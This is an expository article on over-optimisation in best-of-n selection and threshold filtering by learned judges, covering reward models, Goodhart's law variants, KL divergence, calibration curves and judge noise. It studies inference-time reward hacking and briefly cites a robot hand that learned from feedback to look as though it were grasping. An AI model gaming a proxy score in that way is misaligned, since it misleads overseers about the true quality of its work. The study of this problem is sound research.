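# Over-optimisation when a learned judge selects among a model's own samples

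## A model, a learned judge and a choice among samples

Over-optimisation occurs when someone selects so hard on an imperfect measure that the quality they wanted gets worse. With language models, it arises most simply when one model, the base model, writes several answers to a prompt, a second model, the judge, scores them, and the developer returns the highest-scoring answer to the user or keeps it as training data. The judge's score is the proxy score, S. It stands in for the true value, R, which is how good the answer is by the intended standard. Because judges make mistakes, selecting for high scores favours answers they overrate as well as answers that deserve their scores.

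In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ranked 1,000 answers to an arithmetic question by a learned judge's scores, and the top-ranked answer was wrong. In the question, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, Sarah does four times as much as David, and Sarah does 400 pounds. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. Raymond does 200 pounds and David 100, so the correct answer is 100. The top-ranked answer correctly finds David's 100 pounds, but then takes half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's. It gets minus 50, notes that a difference should be positive, and concludes that the answer is 50. It also ignores the instruction to give the final number in a set format. Yu and colleagues attribute its high rank to its appearance of thoroughness, as it is set out in numbered steps, nearly all with an equation. On another question,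 about a loan of $100 at 2% a month for three months, the same judge gave a high score to an answer of $105 and a low score to the correct answer, $106.

A random sample of sixteen from the 1,000 laundry answers would have included the top-ranked one about 1.6% of the time, while selecting from all 1,000 would always have returned it.

### How a judge learns to score

The judge in that example was a reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models' answers. Asked whether it knew who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Data is collected in this form mainly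 because people find choosing between answers much easier than writing an ideal one.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. If two answers to the same prompt have scores S₁ and S₂, then

P(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)).

When two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that people's choices will split evenly. It predicts that 73% of choices will favour the higher-scoring response if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its word-predicting output layer with one that produces a single number.

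Two features of this recipe matter later. First, the annotator chooses a reply without giving a reason. The reply that correctly named Ramaphosa was also longer and more cautious, so a single comparison can't show which of these qualities led the annotator to prefer it. Second, the formula uses only differences between scores. Adding five points to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt separately.

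A verifier learns from answers that have already been graded. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained one on about 160,000 solutions to programming problems, which unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its output) had sorted into correct and incorrect. Their verifier reasons for some 10,000 tokens about a solution and then answers yes or no. Over training, the share of its yeses that were right rose from about 78% to about 89%, so roughly one in nine of the programs it passed was still wrong. When no test can check an answer, experts can grade it instead. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians mark proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded a verifier for giving marks close to theirs. But the verifier could earn full reward for the right mark while citing errors that did not exist in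 the proof, so they trained another model to check its criticisms. The rated quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its marks were no more accurate than before.

The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to grade answers, with no special training. A typical prompt, which *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) prints in full, tells the model to act as an unbiased reviewer, consider usefulness, correctness, creativity and several other qualities, write a short justification, and then give a score from 1 to 10. This scale is too coarse to give sixteen answers sixteen different scores, so the developer must break ties or average several gradings of the same answer.

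### Choosing an answer and choosing training data

Best-of-n, the simplest use of a judge, draws n samples for a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement, of May 2025, describes a version for software. The system made several attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, discarded those that broke tests visible in the code base, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic did not state n, and the gain combines the effects of the tests and the judge. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* gives a cleaner figure for a judge. A critic trained for the purpose chose among five attempts and raised the score from 60.6% to 66.4%.

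A system can also choose among samples without a judge. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on several options, including a majority vote among the final answers. Voting works when answers are numbers, but two correct programs may share hardly a line, so Zhang and colleagues used their verifier instead. Their system runs sixteen threads, each of which writes a solution, collects several verdicts on it and revises it for up to sixteen rounds. The system then picks the solution with the most favourable verdicts. It solved about as many problems as a perfect judge would have solved by picking from sixteen plain attempts, though here too the judge was only partly responsible, because the revisions also helped.

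The second use is the threshold filter, which keeps every sample above a cut-off, or the top fraction q, and trains a model on what is left. In *CacheRL* (2026), a report on agents that call software tools over many turns, GPT-5 graded 1,527 recorded runs, and the 673 that scored at least 3 out of 5 went into the training set. Training on these runs together with 3,689 older examples raised the reward on held-out tasks from 0.432 to 0.607. When trained on the 673 alone, though, the model called tools in 52% of cases, down from 83%. The kept runs averaged 1.5 tool calls, against 8.1 in the older data, because the developers had already restricted the pool to short runs, so the judge's grading did little to cause the drop. A model learns everything its training examples have in common, including features that nobody scored. *RubricHub* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines the two procedures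 by collecting answers from several models, dropping those below a cut-off and training on the best of the remainder.

It is tempting to treat a filter as best-of-n on a larger scale. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and a filter with one cut-off for a whole dataset compares answers to different prompts, which is where the arbitrary zero comes back in. The top-ranked wrong answer about laundry had a score of 0.15. In the same figure Yu and colleagues show a correct answer to a sum about rodents in a pet shop, with a score of 0.31, which came 976th out of 1,000 on its own prompt. A cut-off of 0.2 would keep the 976th and discard the first. (In this instance that would be the right decision, by luck.)

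In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched reward models with and without information about the average rating of each prompt's answers, and had each select the top 30% of the same pool. At the larger of their two model sizes, the reward model without that information ranked slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected were 0.118 points worse on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. So a reward model that does well on within-prompt comparisons, which the common benchmarks test, will not necessarily select good answers from a pool.

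Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score before filtering, using six existing reward models. This made the selected answers less helpful for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were for models trained only on pairs. In practice, the level of a prompt's scores had carried information about which prompts had good answers, even though the Bradley–Terry formula does not fix that level.

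### The score, the preferences and the intention

The word "reward" is often used for three different things: the proxy score, the preferences (or verdicts) the judge learned from, and the value somebody intended. In the laundry case, the score put the wrong answer first, though the intention was plainly a correct sum. We don't know which answer the annotators would have preferred. If they would have caught the slip, the reward model had learned their preferences badly. But they might also have preferred the wrong answer because its explanation was long and orderly, in which case the model had learned their preferences accurately, including their error.

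The best-known experiments on over-optimisation address only the first possibility. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, because human labels were too expensive in the quantity they needed. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The experimenters then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score, which the design defines as the true value. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. OpenAI also sets this problem aside in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n. Most later experiments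 do the same, so their results are best read as measuring the gap between score and labels, without the additional gap between labels and what people want.

The same distinction applies to the agreement rates that developers quote for their filters. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a judge that kept 2,871 of 4,413 generated runs and agreed with a second language model on 91% of a sample of 100. That figure measures agreement between two proxies, and two language models may well make the same mistakes. *Probe to Act* (2026) reports a lower figure, 83.0%, for a judge of web-browsing agents, but it is more informative because the judge was compared with programs that check whether the agent had completed the task. It is still an average over all the runs, whereas the quality of a filter's output depends on how often the judge is wrong about the runs it passes.

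### Goodhart's law

The general principle is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Gao and colleagues trace to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Neither version specifies how the collapse happens or how far it goes.

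Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, took up the question of mechanism. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal and so admits every state of the world whose metric exceeds a threshold, which is a threshold filter under another name. They distinguish four ways for the link between metric and goal to fail:

- Regressional: selection on an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it, so high scorers are predictably worse than their scores suggest.
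- Extremal: selection reaches extreme cases, where the relation that held between measure and goal in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes in the system, and the intervention itself breaks the link between measure and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the regulator's reliance on the measure.

The first two need nothing more than selection, which makes them the natural suspects when a judge picks from a fixed set of samples.

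### Lag and over-optimisation

The popular wording of the law blurs the distinction between lag and over-optimisation. Let V(n) be the expected true value of the answer that best-of-n returns. As n grows, the proxy score of that answer can only go up on average. Lag occurs when V(n) also goes up, but by less than the scores suggest. Over-optimisation occurs when V(n) reaches a peak and then falls, and the n at the peak is the peak budget. Suppose the judge's scores imply a gain of 10 points at n = 4 and 20 points at n = 64. True gains of 6 and 12 points would be lag, whereas true gains of 6 and 4 would be over-optimisation.

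Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the harmful case in much the same way, as one where, past some threshold, true reward falls below its value at the threshold while proxy reward continues to climb. They list it as one of four shapes, beside steady improvement, immediate decline, and a curve that falls at first and then recovers. Lag is a form of steady improvement. As in the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize, a developer who reports progress in the judge's own scores will overstate it. Further samples still help under lag, and the only drawback is the extra computation, but under over-optimisation they make the selected answers worse. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues on school arithmetic, the accuracy of the selected answers peaked at 79.3% and had dropped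 to 71.5% by n = 512.

Telling the two apart requires a measure of true value that is independent of the judge, and a large enough n. Shao and colleagues found that the best of 32 proofs, chosen by the generator's own scores, scored well above the average proof. But their verifier did the scoring, and training had rewarded the generator for predicting the verifier's scores, so the scores could have risen whether or not the proofs improved. (For the competition problems, they did bring in mathematicians.) The OpenHands result avoids this problem because hidden tests decide what counts as a solution. However, it only goes up to five attempts, where the curve was still rising, so it can't rule out a later peak, for example at fifty.

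## How best-of-n selection works mathematically

A quality curve that is still rising at five attempts can peak at fifty, because the winners at larger n come from a different part of the judge's ranking. We can work out which part with elementary probability, and the result is the same for every judge.

Give each sample its score quantile u, the share of the base model's samples for the same prompt that score below it. A sample at u = 0.9 outscores nine tenths of what the model writes for that prompt. If there are no ties, the quantile of one random sample is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, since a tenth of all samples fall in each tenth of the ranking. The winner of n samples lies below u only when all n of them do, and the chance of that is u^n. The density of the winner's quantile is the derivative:

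n·u^(n−1)

At n = 1, the winner's quantile in the judge's ranking is uniformly distributed. As n grows, the distribution concentrates near the top, and its mean is n/(n+1), or 0.8 at n = 4. At n = 64, 47% of winners come from the top 1% of the ranking and only about one in 850 from the bottom 90%.

For this reason, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) objects to benchmarks that average a reward model's accuracy over the whole ranking. A defect confined to the top 1% of the ranking barely changes that average, yet at n = 64 it affects nearly half of the answers that users receive. The objection is sound in principle, but in the paper's tests, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations of task and reward model would do better with a smaller n almost as well as a measure of the top of the ranking did.

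### Ranks and the factor n

The derivation used only the order of the scores. Doubling all the scores for a prompt, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the winner, so their arbitrary zero doesn't matter here. The size of the winner's lead doesn't matter either. A histogram of the scores doesn't show how well selection will work, because two judges can produce identical histograms while ranking the answers in opposite orders. Gui and colleagues tried to predict trouble from the spread of the top scores alone and did no better than chance.

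Best-of-n can make any one answer at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, and if the base model writes it with probability p, the chance that it appears at all is at most n × p. The same limit applies to any class of answers. If the base model writes an abusive reply once in a million samples, best-of-64 will return one at most 64 times in a million, even if the judge ranks abusive replies above everything else.

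The limit applies to good answers too. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, best-of-64 with a perfect judge solves it about 6% of the time. No judge can do better, because the success rate is limited by coverage, meaning how often the base model produces good answers.

### KL divergence

KL divergence condenses the whole shift into one number. Take the answers that selection returns, work out how many times likelier selection has made each of them, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the ratio at quantile u is n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. Averaged over winners, log u is −1/n, so

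KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

A threshold filter is simpler to analyse than best-of-n. If it keeps the top fraction q of answers, each surviving answer becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is log(1/q).

| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | KL of a filter that keeps the top 1/n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
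| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

The filter's figure is higher because it discards everything outside the top 1/n, whereas about 37% of best-of-n winners come from outside it when n is large. A filter would have to keep the top 4.2% to match the 3.2 nats of best-of-64. If the second-best of the n samples is at quantile t, the winner is equally likely to be at any quantile above t. Best-of-n therefore amounts to a filter whose cut-off is the second-best sample's score, which changes with each new set of n samples.

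For a filter with one cut-off across a dataset, log(1/q) measures the combined shift in prompts and answers. If two prompts are equally common and the cut-off keeps every answer to one and none to the other, then q is a half and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats. This divergence comes entirely from the change in the mix of prompts, because the distribution of answers to the remaining prompt is unchanged.

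The table also shows that best-of-n moves away from the base model slowly as n grows. In its work on summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score highly, before true value began to fall. Best-of-n would need some 60,000 samples per prompt to go as far. But OpenAI adds that "not all nats are equal", and the factor-n limit shows one way they differ. Suppose training makes a model give, a tenth of the time, an answer that the base model would write once in 10^43 samples, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. The KL divergence is a little under 10 nats, about the same as for best-of-60,000. Yet best-of-60,000 would practically never return that answer, because it can make an answer at most 60,000 times more likely.

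Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that the actual KL divergence can fall below log n − (n−1)/n, because the n samples can include the same answer more than once. If the base model already gives the top-scoring answer half the time, selection can at most double that answer's probability. The KL divergence then stays below log 2, about 0.7 nats, at every n, while the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64.

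A judge that marks out of ten also produces ties between different answers. If a fifth of the samples earn the top mark and the developer breaks ties at random, selection can make an answer at most five times as likely as it was before selection. At n = 16 there is already a 97% chance that at least one sample has the top mark, so increasing n further changes almost nothing. A coarse scale therefore limits both the harm and the benefit of selection.

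### The calibration curve and V(n)

The results so far hold for any judge, however accurate. The judge's accuracy is described by the calibration curve Q(u), the average true value of samples at quantile u of the judge's ranking. If answers are either right or wrong, Q(u) is the fraction that are right at that quantile. With a perfect judge, Q(u) never falls as u increases, and with a useless one it is flat at the base model's average.

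Given that the winner sits at quantile u, its expected true value is Q(u), because the losing samples affect only which quantile wins. Averaging over the winner's possible quantiles gives

V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

For example, if Q(u) = u, then V(n) = n/(n+1). More generally, if Q(u) = u^k, then V(n) = n/(n+k). The identity also holds when V and Q are averaged over the same prompts. As n grows, V(n) approaches the value of Q at the top of the ranking.

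The value of one more sample follows from the same picture. The new sample matters only if it beats the current winner, and it then moves the result up the curve from the old winner's quantile to its own. It carries the result past a given level u when the old winner is below u, with probability u^n, and the newcomer is above it, with probability 1 − u. Adding up the slope of Q over all the levels it might pass gives

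V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n·(1−u)·Q′(u) du.

The weight u^n·(1−u) is greatest at u = n/(n+1), and for large n it is small away from that peak. So the effect of adding the fifth sample depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 80th percentile, and the effect of the hundredth depends mostly on the slope around the 99th. If average quality falls as the score rises near the 99th percentile (a few bad answers with very high scores would be enough), this may have no visible effect on V(n) at n = 5 but make it fall at n = 100.

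The total weight is 1/((n+1)(n+2)), so returns diminish quickly even without over-optimisation. If Q(u) = u and true value ranges from 0 to 1, the fifth sample adds 0.033 to the expected true value and the 65th adds 0.0002.

### One pool for every n

A tester could measure V(n) by drawing n samples, labelling the winner, and repeating this many times for each n of interest. OpenAI describes a method that takes less work, using an example from WebGPT, its model for answering questions with the help of a web browser. The tester draws one pool of K samples for a prompt, scores and labels them all, and sorts them by score. V(n) is then the average of the winner's label over every possible choice of n samples from the pool.

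This needs no simulation. The answer that ranks j-th from the bottom wins when the choice includes it and takes its other n − 1 members from the j − 1 answers below. Its weight in the average is therefore

C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the top answer this comes to n/K, which is where the 1.6% for the wrong laundry answer came from (16 out of 1,000).

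For example, a pool of five answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, might be wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong. Of the ten possible pairs, the higher-scoring right answer wins three and the other right answer wins two, so the estimate of V(2) is 5/10, or 0.5. The estimates of V(n) for n = 1 to 5 are 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so five labels are enough to estimate the whole curve, which peaks at n = 2.

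One prompt provides far too little data, so for their main experiment on mathematics, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 500 problems and averaged the curves. The estimate is right on average for every n up to 256, but it becomes noisier as n approaches 256, where it depends on a single answer per problem, or 500 of the 128,000 drawn.

Because the pool stays fixed, a tester who changes the judge can attribute any change in V(n) to Q. Gui and colleagues did this with the reward model Tulu-3 8B. When it scored the question and answer together, accuracy peaked at n = 64, and the later drop was too small to distinguish from noise. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower by n = 256. Removing the question also moved the top 1% of answers from 5.4 points above the average for their problems to 3.1 points below it. Much of this damage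 probably came from the change of format rather than the missing question, because most of it disappeared when the experimenters put a placeholder where the question had been and kept the usual chat format.

Results from a pool of 256 samples can't show what happens at n = 10,000. Suppose true value runs from 0 to 1, and two judges have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. Their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)^n, the probability that the winner comes from that top fraction, which is at most n·δ. If δ is one in 100,000, the difference is at most about 0.0026 at n = 256, but it can be almost 1 at n = 1,000,000.

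Gui and colleagues generalise this result. For any pool size K and any margin of error, there is a calibration curve that matches the measured results within that margin up to n = K, but for which V(n) eventually returns to the base model's average. More prompts and more careful labels narrow the margin but can't rule out such a curve. Extrapolating past K therefore requires an assumption about the judge's errors in a region where the pool has few samples. By the same reasoning, a curve that is falling at K may recover later.

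### How often V(n) can turn

If a measured curve rises and then falls, the shape of Q determines whether it must keep falling.

Suppose Q has a single peak, at quantile u*. An extra sample helps by moving the result past levels below u*, where Q is rising, and hurts by moving it past levels above u*. Each time n increases by one, the weight on level u is multiplied by u, so weights above u* shrink more slowly than weights below it, and the harm grows relative to the help. Once an extra sample fails to increase V(n), no later one will increase it. V(n) therefore has at most one peak, which comes at a finite n if Q keeps falling all the way to the top quantile.

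Khalaf and colleagues built a case of this kind. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the proxy score equal to the true value everywhere except in a top band, where the true value fell as the score rose. As n increased, the true value of the selected answers rose at first and then fell.

Gui and colleagues prove the general rule that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. It may have fewer, because averaging smooths some of them away. If Q never falls, V(n) never falls either. The proof resembles Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign. The slopes of Q correspond to the coefficients, and the gain from one more sample corresponds to the polynomial.

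Khalaf and colleagues claim a good deal more. Their theorem covers best-of-n and several related methods, and it holds that expected true value is either monotone or has exactly one extremum, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. It puts no condition on the shape of Q. A calibration curve with three terms is enough to test it:

Q(u) = u − u^10 + u^100

This stays between 0 and 1. It rises to 0.70 near u = 0.77, falls to 0.28 near u = 0.97, and then climbs steeply to 1. By the rule for powers,

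V(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100).

| n | 1 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 64 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

V(n) has two extrema, a peak at n = 4 and a trough at n = 26, so the theorem as printed is false. Gui and colleagues' rule still holds because Q also has two extrema.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which applies a theorem of Samuel Karlin about fixed functions to a function that depends on n. The derivative of V with respect to n is an average, over winners, of Q(u) multiplied by 1/n + log u. For each n, that product changes sign once, from negative at low quantiles to positive at high ones. By Karlin's theorem, averaging a fixed function with one change of sign over a family of distributions like the winners' gives a result with at most one change of sign. But the point at which this function changes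 sign moves with n, from 0.37 at n = 1 to 0.78 at n = 4 and 0.96 at n = 26.

The condition that true reward be non-negative should have raised doubts about the theorem. Adding a constant to Q adds the same constant to V(n) without moving any peak, so the condition excludes nothing and the theorem would apply to every bounded curve, however often it rose and fell. Khalaf and colleagues repeated the claim in their NeurIPS 2025 slides, where they state it for any method that favours higher scores more strongly as its setting increases.

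The error can lead to a poor choice of n. A tester with 32 samples per prompt would see V(n) peak at n = 4 and then decline, mistake this for ordinary over-optimisation, and accept a value of 0.55 when n = 1,000 would give 0.92. V(n) doesn't return to its early peak until n = 85. An automatic search for the point where V(n) stops changing might select n = 26, the worst choice above n = 1.

The four regimes described by Khalaf and colleagues also need a correction. They assign a curve to a regime by the slope of Q at its two ends. If Q slopes up at both ends, the curve improves steadily, and if Q slopes down at both, it declines immediately. If Q slopes up at the bottom and down at the top, the result is over-optimisation. If Q slopes down at the bottom and up at the top, the curve recovers late.

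The slope of Q near the top of the ranking determines what happens at large n, but the slope at the bottom determines very little, because even a single random sample can come from anywhere in the ranking. For example, Q(u) = 0.8 + 0.2u − u² rises only until u = 0.1 and then falls. V(n) drops from 0.57 at n = 1 to 0.43 at n = 2 and keeps falling, even though the slopes at the two ends would classify this case as over-optimisation, where V(n) improves at first. A second sample helps if the average slope of Q over the whole ranking, weighted by u·(1−u), is positive.

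Gui and colleagues point out that averaging over different kinds of prompt can produce a calibration curve with two turns, even if the curve for each prompt has a single peak. The three-term example can arise this way. Suppose that on half the prompts the answers the judge ranks highest are bad, and Q is u − u^10, which rises and then falls to zero at the top. On the other half, good answers are rare and the judge reliably ranks them first, so Q is u^100. The average over all prompts is half of u − u^10 + u^100, which has the same peak and trough as the three-term example. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting such groups separately. Here the peak budget would be 3 for the first group, while the second would keep improving as more samples were drawn.

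## Random error in the judge

The shape of the calibration curve depends on the mistakes the judge makes. The simplest assumption is that each answer's score is its true value plus a random error,

S = R + noise,

where the noise averages zero and is independent of R, so that the judge errs in the same way on good answers and bad ones. This is the setting of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. "Random" here means random across answers. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't remove the error. A language model prompted to grade may give a different mark on each attempt, and averaging several attempts reduces that part of its error, but not the part it repeats.

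### Normal noise

Suppose that R and the noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves), and measure R from the base model's average. If the two have the same variance, they are interchangeable. Neither has a better claim to a high score than the other, so an answer that scores 3 owes, on average, 1.5 to its true value and 1.5 to luck. If the noise has three times the variance of R, treat it as the sum of three independent normal pieces, each with the same variance as R. The score is then a sum of four interchangeable pieces, and R contributes a quarter of it on average. The general rule is

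expected R at score s = s × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(noise)).

The fraction is called the shrinkage factor. Like the calibration curve, the rule applies equally to the winner of best-of-n and to any other answer with the same score.

If both variances are 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average score is about 2.50 and its average true value is about 1.25.

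| n | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean true value | True value with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As n grows, the true value lags further behind the score, but it never falls, because it is a fixed fraction of a score that keeps rising. The noise increases the computation needed, since this judge takes 16 samples to do as well as a perfect judge would with about 6, and 1,000 to do as well as a perfect judge would with about 56.

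### The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse

The same effect occurs at auctions where several bidders estimate the value of one prize, and is known as the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at Atlantic Richfield who wrote about oil leases in 1971. They pointed out that the curse occurs even if the companies' estimates are right on average. Thaler's classroom version is to auction a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

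Best-of-n is closer to the optimiser's curse, in which one person estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options have the same true value and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With thirty options, it is about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

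The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. However, it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in the simulation behind their original figures. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.21 on average.

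Smith and Winkler correct the estimates by combining each one with prior knowledge of how much the options vary. In the normal model, this means multiplying every score by the shrinkage factor, which lowers the winning score among 16 samples from 2.50 to the correct 1.25. Because the factor is the same for every sample, it corrects the developer's forecast without changing which sample wins, so it doesn't reduce regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, separates regret from the error in the winner's estimated value and shows that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants to reduce.

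Shrinkage also requires the two variances, which a developer can estimate only with labelled answers. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original post on the four variants, suggests using a second proxy whose error is independent of the first proxy's. One judge picks the winner and the other scores it. Since the second judge's errors did not affect the choice, its average score for the winners is an unbiased estimate of their true value. Independence is hard to achieve because two language models trained on similar data are likely to overrate some of the same answers.

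Shrinkage can change the choice when the noise differs from sample to sample. Suppose the judge's noise has a variance of 3 on long proofs and 1 on short ones, while R has a variance of 1 for both. A long proof with a score of 3 shrinks to 0.75 and a short proof with a score of 2 shrinks to 1, so the short proof is the better choice. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Nine others each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Five of those labels are above 50, and the highest is 60. If a chooser knew that boxes typically hold 45 coins, give or take 5, the label of 60 would shrink to about 49, and the chooser would pick the box labelled 50.

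*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), which studies product experiments at Meta, likewise replaces a uniform correction with one that depends on each experiment's characteristics. To do this for a judge, a developer would need an estimate of the judge's error on each answer, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide.

### Whether lag counts as Goodhart's law

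*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law at all. Its example is height as a measure of basketball ability. The tallest person is unlikely to be the best player, but if a seven-footer is better on average than someone of six foot three, then height is no worse a measure at the top of its range than in the middle, so selecting on it hasn't made it less accurate. On this view, the law should cover only failures beyond the obvious ones that come from using an imperfect measure.

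Manheim, who wrote the later paper with Garrabrant, replied in the comments that they had accepted some of these points in it and addressed others. In particular, the paper connects the regressional variant more clearly to the way "tails come apart", meaning that even when two quantities are strongly correlated, the highest cases of one are usually not the highest of the other. The objector concedes that this is unintuitive, and that correlation is usually weaker among high scorers alone.

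In the normal model with equal variances, the correlation between score and true value falls from 0.71 over all samples to 0.38 within the top tenth by score and 0.30 within the top hundredth. The measure gets worse in that sense because the scores in the top hundredth are close together, so noise accounts for most of the differences in true value. An extra point of score still raises the expected true value by half a point there, as it does everywhere else. V(n) depends on that slope, so for someone choosing n, the objection is the stronger argument. *Goodhart Taxonomy* itself calls the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four and advises choosing the highest scorer anyway.

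### Three shapes of noise

The normal model assumes no limit to how good an answer can be. Many tasks have one, and the outcome then depends on how quickly the judge's errors become rarer as their size increases.

Take a base model that is right half the time, with R = 1 for a right answer and R = 0 for a wrong one. An answer that scores s is either a right answer with an error of s − 1 or a wrong answer with an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is right are the base model's odds multiplied by

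p(s − 1) / p(s),

where p is the density of the noise, or how common an error of that size is. A high score is therefore good evidence only if the larger error is much rarer than the smaller one. The table gives the share of answers that are right at each score, for three kinds of noise.

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
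| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

When the judge's error is normally distributed, here with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a large error falls by a bigger factor with each further point. The higher an answer's score, the less likely the answer is to be wrong, so V(n) keeps rising towards 100%, though slowly.

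Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|error|), which falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional point of error. To reach a given high score, a wrong answer needs one more point of error than a right one, whether the score is 3 or 100, so the odds in favour of a right answer stay at 2.7 to 1. V(n) therefore rises to a plateau at 73%, where more samples stop helping but do no harm.

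The heavy-tailed column uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls as a power of the error. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right. At very high scores, the share of right answers returns to the base model's 50%, and so V(n) does too. Gui and colleagues calculate a peak budget of 11, where V(n) is roughly 72%. It falls to about 66% at n = 100 and 58% at n = 1,000. The peak budget depends mostly on how heavy the tail is. It is 5 with one degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 with five, and tripling the size of the noise barely changes it.

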